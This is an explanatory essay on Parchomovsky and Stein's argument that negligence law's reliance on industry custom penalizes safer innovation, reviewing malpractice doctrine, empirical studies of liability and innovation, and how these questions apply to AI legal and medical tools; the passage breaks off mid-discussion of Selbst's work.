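# Parchomovsky and Stein's "Torts and Innovation" and negligence liability for new AI systems

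## What industry custom does in American tort law

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money, and most American lawsuits over accidents depend on whether the defendant was careful enough. In *Torts and Innovation* (*Michigan Law Review*, 2008), Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein argue that courts judge this by custom, the usual safety practice in an industry or profession at the time. Following custom therefore keeps people fairly safe from lawsuits, while departing from it exposes them, even if the different method injures fewer people. Parchomovsky and Stein describe this as a tax on innovators and a subsidy for those who copy conventional technology. They propose either ending custom's special status or giving selected innovations the same status. Writers on AI liability now face a related problem, because AI developers have little settled practice that a court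 could use to judge whether a defendant was careful enough.

The whole argument rests on a claim about what the law is, and a good part of that claim is open to dispute.

### Negligence, strict liability and the Hand formula

Under negligence, a defendant pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, and the level of care the law requires is called the standard of care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was. American courts apply negligence to most accidents and keep strict liability for a few categories, such as unusually hazardous activities and products that leave the factory with a flaw. James Henderson explains in *Tort vs. Technology* (2016) that, under negligence, the victim bears the loss if the defendant struck a reasonable balance between the cost of accidents and the cost of preventing them.

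Judge Learned Hand expressed that balance as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. A defendant who omits a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the harm. Since most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, P has to stand for how much the precaution lowers the probability.

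Suppose an alarm costs a warehouse $1,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a fire that would do $200,000 of damage to the neighbors from 2% to 1%. The alarm prevents 0.01 × $200,000 = $2,000 of expected harm a year, more than its cost, so a warehouse without one is negligent. If the alarm cost $3,000 a year, going without it would be reasonable. A warehouse that buys the $1,000 alarm and has a fire anyway owes the neighbors nothing under negligence. Under strict liability, it would still expect to pay $2,000 a year, the remaining 1% chance of $200,000 in damage.

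This calculation doesn't include what other warehouses do, so the answer is the same even if none of them has an alarm. Custom matters in practice because juries seldom have numbers like these, and an industry's habits are some evidence of which precautions sensible people have found worth the money.

### Following custom and departing from it

Whether following custom protects a defendant is a separate question from whether departing from custom counts against one. The subsidy to conventional technology that Parchomovsky and Stein describe depends on the first question, and the tax on innovators they describe depends on the second.

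In ordinary negligence cases, courts settled long ago that following industry custom does not by itself protect a defendant. In *The T. J. Hooper* (2d Cir. 1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing the weather reports because the crews' own radio sets did not work. Judge Learned Hand found that only one line equipped its tugs with radios. He still held the tugs' owner at fault, because an adequate set cost little and gave the barges a great deal of protection. A whole industry, he wrote, "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". His reasoning anticipated the Hand formula by fifteen years, and it penalized a defendant for being slow to innovate.

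The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors, takes the same position. Its Restatements summarize the law, and courts often follow them but are not bound to. Under § 13 of its Third Restatement of Torts, quoted in Open Casebook's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, complying with custom is evidence of care "but does not preclude a finding of negligence".

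Parchomovsky and Stein write that courts presume negligence when a defendant fails to follow its industry's safety customs, and that the defendant may find this presumption very hard to rebut. The usual rule is weaker. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), where a tenant was hurt by a shower door made of ordinary glass, New York's highest court held that ignoring a custom "may serve to establish liability" if the departure caused the accident. Under the Restatement's still narrower rule, a departure is evidence of negligence when it increases risk, and even then the jury may find that the defendant took reasonable care. Read literally, this rule does not let a plaintiff use the departure as evidence of negligence if the defendant's unusual method is safer than the customary one.

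The defendant still has to convince a jury that the method is safer, and here the premise has some force. Jurors who learn that the plaintiff was hurt when the defendant departed from a practice the whole industry follows have a simple explanation for the injury. Henderson reads Parchomovsky and Stein as claiming that evidence of a departure tends to persuade juries, whatever the formal rule. He doubts that courts should respond by excluding evidence of custom, since an innovator may need it to show how much safer the new method is. But the narrower claim is plausible, and it requires only that jurors give custom more weight than it deserves, not that custom be "the benchmark". How much more is an empirical question that can't be settled from doctrine.

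### Product design

Custom has no role when a product leaves the factory different from its design. The court compares the product with the manufacturer's plans, and the manufacturer is strictly liable for the harm. Disputes about innovation concern the design itself, and courts in most states ask whether that design was reasonable given its risks and benefits. Henderson regards this as a negligence test in practice.

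Following custom doesn't guarantee a designer protection either. New Mexico's standard jury instruction treats compliance with industry custom as evidence of ordinary care that is "not conclusive" (NMOneSource), and the state has a comparable instruction for strict liability claims. In *Rossell v. Volkswagen* (1985), Arizona's Supreme Court reasoned that courts let doctors set their own legal standard because they trust doctors to put the public's protection ahead of profit, but do not extend that trust to automotive engineers (discussed in Peters, *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, 2024).

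Parchomovsky and Stein say that a manufacturer who departs from industry custom runs a greater risk of a finding that the product is unsafe. The way plaintiffs prove a design defect gives this some support. A plaintiff must normally show that a reasonable alternative design was available, and the conventional product is the obvious candidate. Henderson himself says that custom may be a plaintiff's best proof that a safeguard was technically feasible. But the alternative must also be safer, and a conventional design that injures more people overall should fail that test.

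Henderson adds that courts refuse to condemn whole categories of product. A plaintiff may argue that a bicycle's handlebars were too short, but not that it should have had three wheels, because a tricycle is a different product. He imagines an "airbike", a seat with a propeller that rides on downward jets of air. An injured rider could argue that the company should have made a safer airbike, but not that it should have sold a bicycle instead. If that is right, a radical departure from custom gets more protection than a modest one, because the modest one stays in the same category as its conventional rivals. But the rule Henderson relies on covers categories that are "generally available and widely used and consumed". A new product is not yet any of these, so his extension of the rule to breakthroughs is a prediction about what courts would do.

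Henderson makes these points as part of a larger argument that American tort law accommodates disruptive technology, by which he means inventions that replace an existing approach instead of improving it. Courts have not imposed strict liability merely for distributing new technology. They judge a defendant by the risks it could have known about when it acted. They have traditionally refused to review the designs of prescription drugs and medical devices and have heard only complaints about warnings, although some courts now review designs too.

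This should reassure a firm that fears an undiscovered danger in its product. It is less helpful to the innovators Parchomovsky and Stein have in mind, such as a physician whose new treatment has a known failure rate lower than the customary treatment's. That risk was foreseeable, and the dispute is over what the court should compare it with. Henderson also describes his assessment of the system as "empirically nonrigorous", so it can't rule out that fear of liability discourages innovators. On the law of product design, though, his argument is stronger than theirs, because custom is evidence about alternatives, while the test is one of costs and benefits.

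### Medicine

The premise fits medicine much better. Under the traditional rule that Peters describes, whether a doctor met the standard of care depends solely on whether the doctor followed custom. Courts have defended the rule by arguing that lay jurors should not be able to declare a widely used treatment negligent, and by citing the trust in doctors' motives that the Arizona court mentioned. In 2017 Wisconsin's Supreme Court went as far as affirming a decision on the basis that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

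Even in medical malpractice, courts were moving away from the custom standard before Parchomovsky and Stein wrote. Peters found that by 2000 twelve jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine others asked what a reasonable physician would have done, together about 40% of the states. He now says that nearly half the states have abandoned the custom standard as a matter of law and that many of the rest ignore it in practice. Part of the reason is that nobody can reliably establish what the custom is. Expert witnesses usually don't know what fraction of doctors would have acted as the defendant did, so trial judges let them testify about whether the care was acceptable.

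In May 2024 the American Law Institute approved its first Restatement of medical malpractice law, as the Healthcare Perspectives Blog reported in *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025). The new standard is the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers", and custom is evidence of what meets it. Nikolic (2026), in *Regarded as Competent*, calls this a real improvement for innovators, because a method that peers consider reasonable no longer exposes its user to liability merely for being unusual. The Restatement also favors defendants in its treatment of written practice guidelines. A doctor can use compliance with an authoritative guideline as a defense, but a patient cannot prove a breach solely by showing that the doctor departed from one.

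It is less clear how far this helps a real pioneer. The test is still what similar doctors believe to be competent. A defendant who relies on a minority approach has to produce evidence that a second school of thought exists, and the first surgeon to use a technique doesn't belong to one. She would need colleagues to testify that a method they don't use themselves was competent. A jury also can't just apply the Hand formula to the two treatments. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court did something close to that, finding eye doctors negligent for omitting a glaucoma test that the whole profession omitted. But Nikolic notes that the new Restatement contains an illustration with similar facts, in which the patient offers a common-sense cost-benefit argument without an expert witness and loses. States don't have to adopt any of the new Restatement, and New York's highest court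 has called customary practice the "touchstone" of malpractice analysis.

Existing law may let some doctors defend a departure from custom. Clarence Morris argued in 1942 that custom cannot be the measure for a defendant whose working conditions differ greatly from the rest of the trade's. For such a person, he wrote, "there is no customary way of acting-under-the-circumstances". Mark Geistfeld, in a 2015 review for Jotwell, applies this to medicine. If the usual treatment suits most patients but not this one, the custom doesn't govern the case, and the doctor should be able to defend a departure on that ground. The argument seems sound for the unusual patient. It is much weaker for a doctor who has found a better treatment for the usual patient, because the custom was made for those circumstances and only the tool is new. Counting the tool itself as a changed circumstance would stretch Morris's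 point a good deal.

Henderson accepts that the medical rule has this effect and defends it. He thinks individual practitioners should not try radical techniques on their own initiative, and that society is arguably better off leaving experiments to leaders of the profession at major medical centers. The two sides therefore agree about what the traditional rule does in medicine, and the premise holds there in states that still apply the rule. By Peters's count, slightly more than half of states do so formally, and fewer do so in practice.

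### Two rules of evidence

Parchomovsky and Stein also argue that custom affects negligence cases indirectly, through rules about proof. One is *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", which allows a jury to infer negligence from the accident alone. Webb (2007), in *The Law of Falling Objects*, traces it to *Byrne v. Boadle*, an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by who could not show what anyone inside had done wrong. A jury may draw the inference when the accident is unusual and the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused it.

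On Parchomovsky and Stein's account, custom determines what counts as unusual. An injury looks like bad luck if it occurs despite conventional precautions, but like somebody's fault if the precaution was unfamiliar. The plaintiff can then get to a jury without identifying any careless act, and the defendant faces serious pressure to settle. This could happen, but a judge could also decline to infer fault, because the inference depends on experience that accidents of this kind rarely occur without carelessness, and nobody has that experience with a new device.

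The second rule comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal court refused to hear expert evidence based on an early lie detector. Under *Frye*, a court admits expert testimony based on a scientific technique only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique. Parchomovsky and Stein worry that an innovator's experts will, almost by definition, fall outside the consensus. The jury would then learn that the defendant departed from custom without hearing the reasons.

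The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts with a more flexible test of reliability in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), fifteen years before "Torts and Innovation" appeared. Most states have since made the same change, including Florida in 2019 and Maryland in 2020. A handful, including New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania, still use *Frye*, and because most injury suits are in state courts, it still governs many cases.

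Even there, the rule concerns the expert's technique, not the defendant's product. An engineer who tests a new brake with standard methods, or a physician who reports an ordinary clinical trial of a new treatment, is using generally accepted techniques. The rule hurts an innovator only when the evidence of safety depends on a new way of measuring safety. It can also help an innovator by excluding a plaintiff's expert who has a novel theory of how the device caused the injury.

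## Why judging by custom can discourage a safer innovation

In states that still judge doctors by custom, a doctor could lose money by switching to a safer treatment. Parchomovsky and Stein base their argument about innovation on this possibility. Departing from custom raises an innovator's expected liability, which is the chance that she causes an injury multiplied by her average legal cost when she does. Improving the innovation doesn't remove the extra liability, because it comes from departing from custom, not from carelessness. Inventors and their customers foresee this, so some methods that would have prevented injuries never come into use.

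The argument applies to inventions that replace customary practice, not to those that add to it. If a surgeon performs a customary operation with a monitor that warns of trouble, for example, a patient would struggle to argue that using the monitor was negligent.

### Jane's method

Parchomovsky and Stein give the example of Jane, a physician who invents a new way to stabilize the heads of people with back injuries from car accidents. Her method leaves 2% of patients with permanent damage to the spine, compared with 5% for the customary treatment, and the two cost the same. If the injury is valued at $1 million, a figure that is not in the original example, the expected harm per patient is 0.05 × $1 million = $50,000 under the customary treatment and 0.02 × $1 million = $20,000 under Jane's. Switching would reduce the expected harm by $30,000 per patient at no extra cost.

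The doctor's own incentives favor the customary method. Parchomovsky and Stein think it quite possible that doctors who follow custom will defeat every lawsuit, while doctors who use Jane's method will have to compensate every patient it injures. In that case, expected liability is zero for a doctor who follows custom and $20,000 per patient for one who uses Jane's method. If enough doctors accepted that liability, her method would become customary and later adopters would be protected, so each doctor does better by waiting for others to adopt it first.

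This is the tax on innovators and the subsidy for copying conventional technology. In the example, "subsidy" is the more accurate word, because the distortion arises from the doctor who follows custom, causes $50,000 of harm and pays for none of it. Jane pays $20,000, which is exactly the harm her method causes. If all doctors had to pay for the harm they cause, she would have a $30,000 advantage.

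Jane can reduce her liability by improving her method. If she refines it until it injures only 1% of patients, her expected liability falls to $10,000. Her case therefore doesn't fit Parchomovsky and Stein's statement that the law's effect on incentives is perverse when an innovator can't reduce her liability by improving her innovation. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that Jane can't match a competitor who pays nothing unless she eliminates injuries altogether.

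This result depends on doctors who follow custom paying nothing, or close to it. But doctors are sometimes held liable for carrying out a customary treatment badly, and some of Jane's injured patients would never sue. If doctors who follow custom pay for 10% of the injuries they cause, their expected liability is $5,000 per patient, and Jane's is higher only if she pays for more than 25% of the injuries she causes.

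### Fewer inventions, or different ones

Custom directly affects what happens after an injury, including who wins the lawsuit and how much a defendant will pay to settle. Research happens years earlier, and liability affects it only through what people expect. Parchomovsky and Stein divide innovation into having an idea, research and development (R&D), and selling the result, and they assume that inventors face no tort liability until they sell.

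The effect on earlier research therefore depends on what the research costs. Parchomovsky and Stein predict that where R&D is cheap, many inventors will finish the work, perhaps patent it, and then stop, leaving society with inventions that nobody uses. Where R&D is expensive, inventors need large sales to recover their investment and may never begin. Products that do reach the market will cost more. If this is right, counting only patents could miss much of the damage.

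Parchomovsky and Stein also argue that inventors will aim for small improvements within a conventional framework and neglect real breakthroughs. This is hard to reconcile with their concession that an innovation will probably appear anyway if it improves substantially on the alternatives. The two claims are consistent only if an invention's distance from custom is distinct from the size of its benefit. In that case, the inventions most at risk are unfamiliar ones with moderate benefits, and a breakthrough that saves a great many lives should usually survive.

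### How much extra liability it takes

A simple model by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo helps to put numbers on this. In Galasso and Luo's *Punishing Robots* (2019), a chapter on liability and innovation in AI, a firm sells a product based on an old technology, O, and can try to develop a new one, N. The model uses these quantities:

- bO and bN are the expected profits from the old and new technologies, before liability.
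- rO and rN are the probabilities that using the product injures someone.
- H is the firm's expected liability cost if an injury happens. It includes the chance of a lawsuit, and costs that insurance doesn't cover, such as employees' time and damage to the firm's reputation.
- x is the probability that the research succeeds. The firm chooses x and pays x²/2 for it, so each increase costs more than the one before.

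Profit after liability is b − rH for either technology. The firm sells the new product with probability x and the old one otherwise, so it chooses x to maximize

x(bN − rN·H) + (1 − x)(bO − rO·H) − x²/2.

Raising x slightly gains the difference between the two profits and costs x. The firm stops where these are equal, which gives

x* = (bN − bO) + (rO − rN)H.

If the right-hand side is negative, the firm does no research.

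In this formula, H multiplies the new technology's safety advantage, rO − rN, which is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 for Jane's method. A rise in H leads to more research if the new technology is safer and less if it is riskier. A uniform increase in liability therefore favors safer technology, and the common view that liability simply discourages innovation is wrong even in theory. Liability matters less when the new technology is far more profitable than the old one, because the firm will then develop it at almost any plausible H.

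Parchomovsky and Stein's complaint, however, is that liability isn't uniform. The model can represent this with one change, which is not in Galasso and Luo's chapter: let an injury cost the firm HO under the old technology and HN under the new one. Then

x* = (bN − bO) + rO·HO − rN·HN.

If profits are equal, Jane's method is worth developing when 0.05·HO is greater than 0.02·HN. Liability discourages it only if the liability cost per injury is more than 2.5 times that of the customary method. Between 1 and 2.5 times, her incentive is weaker than it would be under uniform liability, but her expected liability is still lower than with the customary method. If a method lowered the injury rate only from 5% to 4.5%, a ratio of 1.12 would be enough to discourage it.

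Judging by custom can steer research toward small improvements even when the gap between HN and HO is too small to stop Jane's method from competing with the old treatment. Suppose an inventor could refine the old treatment so that it injured 4% of patients, and courts treated the refined version as customary. If profits and research costs are the same, the inventor will prefer the refinement to Jane's method once HN is more than twice HO. At 2.25 times, Jane's method would still beat the old treatment, but the inventor would choose the refinement, which would prevent one injury per hundred patients, while Jane's method would prevent three.

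Equal profits is a strong assumption, though. In the extreme version of the example, patients who get the customary treatment bear the whole $50,000 of expected harm, while Jane's patients receive compensation. If patients knew this, they should be willing to pay up to $50,000 more for her treatment, and her extra liability is only $20,000. W. Kip Viscusi makes the general point in the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* (2012) that a product's price includes the cost of the producer's liability, so consumers in effect buy insurance along with the product. Custom discourages Jane only to the extent that the market fails to reward her for safety. In medicine the market largely fails to do so, because patients can seldom compare injury rates and insurers set many of the prices.

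HN may also exceed HO for reasons unrelated to custom rules. In a 1999 experiment by Viscusi, judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new products with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, cite this result along with hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an injury that someone should have foreseen it. These findings make it more likely that unfamiliar products face extra liability, but less likely that custom rules are the whole cause.

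### Evidence on the amount of liability

Most large statistical studies of liability and innovation examine what happens when liability as a whole rises or falls, so they test whether liability discourages innovation, not whether judging by custom does. None of the large studies measures the ratio of HN to HO.

Viscusi and Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) compared liability insurance costs with R&D spending at large American manufacturers in the early 1980s. Where expected liability costs were low or moderate, firms with higher costs did more R&D. The relationship turned negative only at very high costs. Viscusi and Moore estimate that liability raised R&D intensity by 15% at the sample average. The link was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were redesigning products to make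 them safer. But the study compared firms over a few years, and firms that innovate a lot may simply have products that cost more to insure.

A later study by Galasso and Luo is more convincing because it used changes in state law. Some states cap the damages that malpractice victims can recover for noneconomic losses such as pain and suffering. Galasso and Luo report that, between 1985 and 2005, the introduction of a cap was associated with a 15% fall in medical device patenting. The fall was largest in the fields where doctors were most likely to face a malpractice claim, and the most and least valuable patents seemed unaffected. They conclude that doctors with less to fear from lawsuits had less demand for technologies that help them avoid injuring patients, such as monitoring and diagnostic devices.

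This is hard to reconcile with the extreme version of Jane's case as a description of medicine in general. If doctors who followed custom paid nothing, a cap would have reduced liability only for those who departed from it, and patenting should have risen. But a monitoring device can help a doctor carry out customary care without mistakes. The study is good evidence that malpractice liability encourages inventions that help in this way, but weak evidence about inventions that would replace the customary treatment.

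Galasso and Luo did find a large chilling effect in medical implants. Vitek, the leading producer of jaw implants in the 1980s, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after its implants began to fail. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of raw material for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million, while DuPont's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars. Similar suits followed over silicone breast implants. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, and in one survey about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant producers.

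Galasso and Luo's *When does product liability risk chill innovation* (2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. American firms' implant patents also declined relative to those of foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers. Patenting by the suppliers didn't fall noticeably, since implants were a tiny part of their business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or producing the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. The 2022 published version also describes the effect on implants as large and negative.

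The suppliers left because their possible legal costs were enormous compared with what they earned from implants. Custom had little to do with it, since Vitek's product had federal approval and surgeons across the country regarded it as state of the art. A similar mismatch between legal costs and earnings could threaten an unconventional product, but it threatens conventional ones too, and the decline affected implants in general.

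The newest study, by Galasso and Luo, covers lawsuits against the makers of the products themselves. It was published in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2026, but the figures here come from the 2024 working paper. Galasso and Luo follow 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020 and measure new products by applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). While a firm was defending a mass lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the same product category. The decline was about half as large for other firms in that category. Applications did not fall in other product categories, and in the affected category they recovered soon after the litigation ended.

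Patenting did not fall during the lawsuits. This resembles Parchomovsky and Stein's prediction that inventions will stay on the shelf, but the inventions were shelved only temporarily, and Galasso and Luo offer explanations that don't involve custom. For example, a firm may delay a redesign because plaintiffs could use it as evidence that the original was defective. Devices introduced during and after litigation also appeared to be safer, since deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported to the FDA. This measure is imperfect because the reports don't show how many patients used each device.

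To test whether the lawsuits caused the slowdown, Galasso and Luo used a 2008 Supreme Court decision, *Riegel v. Medtronic*, which protected devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from many state-law claims. Litigation over those devices dropped after the decision, and an analysis based on that change again found that lawsuits reduced new product introductions.

Galasso and Luo think the evidence as a whole suggests that American product liability does not substantially chill investment in innovation. That seems right for the total amount of innovation, although most of the evidence comes from medical devices. They add that the shift toward safer products may come "at the expense of new technologies that impose novel risks", and they call for research that measures this. Jane's method could count as either a safer product or a technology with novel risks, because it is safer than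 the customary treatment and may also fail in ways nobody has seen before.

### Evidence on the custom standard

Michael Frakes has come closest to testing the custom rule. American courts once judged doctors by local custom, but states gradually replaced this with a national standard. The change altered which practices protected a doctor from liability, without directly changing how much a losing doctor had to pay. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, estimates that a state's use of various treatments and tests moved 30% to 50% closer to the national rate after the state adopted the national standard. Frakes and colleagues (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards*, found the same convergence in county surgery rates, with a larger effect in rural counties.

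Geistfeld thinks these studies confirm that doctors may avoid treatments outside the custom to protect themselves from lawsuits. In the studies, doctors changed how they treated patients when the legally favored custom changed, apparently without any new medical reason. A doctor who responds to the law in this way could well hesitate to use Jane's method.

But the doctors in these studies moved from one custom to another that many colleagues elsewhere already followed. Frakes did not measure whether doctors adopted new treatments more slowly or whether inventors abandoned them. The case for those effects is still mostly theoretical.

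Frakes's work also helps to explain why doctors' weak response to damage caps is little evidence that the custom standard is harmless. In *The Surprising Relevance of Medical Malpractice Law* (2015), he argues that a custom standard mostly reinforces what doctors already do for financial and other reasons. A cap lowers the penalty for departing from custom but leaves those reasons in place, so treatment changes little. Changing the standard itself can have a much larger effect. He imagines heart patients who customarily receive bypass surgery although the best evidence is against it. If courts judged doctors by the evidence, surgeons who followed the custom would immediately risk liability, and many might stop operating on these patients. Frakes and Jena also suggest that doctors may respond more to a change in the clinical standard than to limits on damages.

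## Negligence standards for new AI systems

At least three works on AI liability cite "Torts and Innovation", but none tests its claim about custom. In a 2019 chapter, Galasso and Luo cite it and earlier work by Peter Huber for the view that high damages awards make firms less willing to develop new technologies, even ones that might be better than customary products. They then argue that the evidence is more mixed. Their summary of "Torts and Innovation" is loose, because Parchomovsky and Stein's objection would hold even if damages were modest, as long as innovators had to pay them more often than firms that follow custom.

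Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), stay closer to "Torts and Innovation", which they cite for the point that a doctor who departs from custom risks liability for any resulting harm, even if the innovation is beneficial on average. But they think this problem is fading because state courts are giving up their deference to medical custom, partly in response to such criticism. They take this trend from Peters's survey of the law up to 2000, so "Torts and Innovation", published in 2008, can't have caused it.

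In *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, Amir, Chriki and Omer (2026) apply the argument to AI services that give legal advice. They borrow the phrase "anti-innovation bias" and predict that companies will avoid offering the most useful services for fear that departing from accepted practice will increase their liability. Accepted practice here is presumably review by a lawyer, which they regard as a major obstacle to cheap legal help.

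One of their examples shows how a comparison with custom can mislead in a way that Jane's case doesn't. Joe wants an airline to refund a $50 ticket. A lawyer would cost him $500 and an AI adviser $10. If the AI gave him only an even chance of recovering the money, he would still be paying $10 for a claim worth $25. A court that compared the AI with a competent lawyer might well find it inadequate, but Joe was never going to hire a lawyer. An innovation can therefore be riskier than the customary service and still leave its users better off. (The advice could also cost Joe more than the fee, since courts have penalized people for filing AI-generated arguments that cite fictitious cases.)

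Amir and colleagues also give good reasons to doubt that liability is holding these companies back. Many disclaim responsibility in their terms of service, some have too little money to pay a large judgment, and their customers can't afford to sue. Such companies have little to fear from the custom rules. Bans on practicing law without a license look like a bigger obstacle.

### Doctors and AI advice

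In medicine, Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen raised a similar worry in 2019, starting from malpractice law. In their example, a hospital's AI tool recommends an unusual dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. According to the summary in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), they argue that tort law favors standard care, so a doctor who accepts the recommendation takes on a greater risk of liability. Gerke has since told Medical Economics that doctors can protect themselves by following the standard of care, which may discourage them from taking AI advice that is correct but unusual.

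Following an AI's correct advice is still risky for a doctor, because even the best available treatment fails some patients, and those are the patients who sue. A doctor who cared only about avoiding lawsuits would follow the AI only when its advice matched ordinary practice, so the AI would rarely change anyone's treatment.

The doctor has a defense that Jane lacks. Morris's argument that custom can't govern unusual circumstances fits a tool that recommends an unusual dose because of something in this patient's file. But the doctor may not know what that something is. Froomkin and colleagues point out that a hospital relying on a neural network often can't explain a particular diagnosis and has to fall back on the program's overall success rate. That rate shows that the tool works well on average, but it doesn't show that this patient was unusual. It should count for a lot where the test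 is reasonable care, but perhaps not where the test is custom.

Froomkin and colleagues mainly worry about the opposite problem. They expect malpractice law to require the use of AI for some kinds of diagnosis once it is demonstrably better at them than doctors. By "better" they mean that it makes significantly fewer false positives without making more false negatives, or the reverse, or improves on both. A hospital that relied on human doctors without a good excuse would then risk liability for each missed diagnosis.

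Their historical examples suggest that the standard of care can change quickly. In 1910 a Washington court excused the failure to take an X-ray, after hearing that doctors used X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care". By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to establish negligence, unless the doctor had an answer. Automated defibrillators became the standard of care for first responders about ten years after the first articles on their clinical use. AI could spread faster than either, because a hospital can send its scans to a remote system instead of buying a machine.

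Turning the first problem into the second takes more than greater accuracy, and what else it takes depends on the state. Where courts ask what reasonable care requires, strong evidence and a low price might be enough even if few hospitals had adopted the system, as they were for the radios in *The T. J. Hooper*. Where custom still governs, doctors would have to adopt the system first. Korinek, a professor who studies the impact of AI on business, takes something like the second view in Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation*. He says there must first be a consensus that using AI is best practice, which would require definitive evidence of its superiority, professional guidelines and validated standards.

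Under the new Restatement, following a guideline can protect a doctor from liability, but departing from one doesn't by itself prove a breach. If a state adopted this rule and a guideline endorsed an AI tool, there could be an intermediate period when doctors were fairly safe whether or not they used the tool, before declining to use it became risky.

Medicine generally doesn't seem to have reached that stage. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, using AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent. The review also reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. In the United States, Stanford HAI (2024) analyzed 51 cases, some involving ordinary software, and called the case law on physical injuries from AI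 or software "sparse".

If the law did come to require AI, the original problem would return in reverse, and departing from the machine's advice would be the risky choice. Froomkin and colleagues think a doctor who overrode a generally superior system would be taking "a terrible malpractice risk". They describe how this happened with electronic fetal monitoring, which tracks a baby's heartbeat during labor. Early studies suggested it would halve deaths during labor and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those predictions, but malpractice verdicts continued, and hospitals now use monitoring in about 85% of American births.

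They also fear a "diagnostic monoculture", in which AI systems learn mainly from the results of their own recommendations and no doctor produces the data that would reveal a mistake. They propose making meaningful human participation part of the standard of care, and concede that this would be expensive. It would also create the kind of barrier that Parchomovsky and Stein object to, because a clinic would be negligent for leaving the doctor out even if its AI did better alone.

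### How jurors judge the doctor

Price, Gerke and Cohen's prediction depends partly on what jurors think, and Tobia and colleagues tested it in March 2020 with a survey of American adults. Each participant read one of four versions of the chemotherapy story. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of the 2,060 people who finished, mostly for failing comprehension questions, but including them didn't change the results.

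Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults in 2023. The average ratings are easiest to compare when arranged by the dose the patient received:

| Dose given | Did the AI recommend it? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
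|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Unusual | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In the 2020 survey, giving the standard dose raised a doctor's rating by 0.68 points whether or not the AI recommended it. This supports Parchomovsky and Stein's assumption that jurors hold a departure from custom against the defendant. But following the AI's advice raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. A doctor who received unusual advice was therefore rated higher for following it than for giving the standard dose, the reverse of what Price, Gerke and Cohen feared.

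Both effects were much smaller among Americans in 2023, at 0.29 and 0.42 points. The gap between following and rejecting unusual advice was no longer statistically significant, nor was it significant among German adults. It therefore seems safer to conclude that rejecting unusual advice does little to protect a doctor than to conclude that following it protects them.

Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The physicians considered following unusual AI advice about as reasonable as following standard advice. If anything, they gave custom less weight than the public did.

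The result might extend to states that judge doctors by custom, because Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked whether most doctors would have made the same decision. But a jury in those states would hear expert witnesses on what doctors customarily do, and the participants heard none. No one can convert these ratings into the ratio of liability costs that determines whether a method like Jane's is worth developing, either.

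A bigger limitation is that the AI in the story had regulatory approval and the hospital used it routinely, so consulting it was already customary, even if the dose it recommended wasn't. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the first hospital to install an unfamiliar system, which is closer to the innovator Parchomovsky and Stein have in mind.

### Liability rules for developers

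The developer of a new kind of AI system has less industry custom to depart from. Where there is no custom, a court has to decide directly what reasonable care required, which should help an innovator whose system is safer. This also leaves much uncertain, and legal scholars disagree about who would benefit from the uncertainty.

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, thinks that people injured when doctors, financial advisers and others use AI to make decisions would lose out. Courts normally work out what reasonable care means as people become familiar with a technology, but he doubts that this will happen quickly enough with AI, because companies keep their systems secret, the same tool can behave differently in different settings, and the technology changes fast. People also value these tools for finding patterns that humans can't see, so a user often can't foresee the errors.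 The errors then become "statistical certainties embedded within the technology", and no user is at fault.

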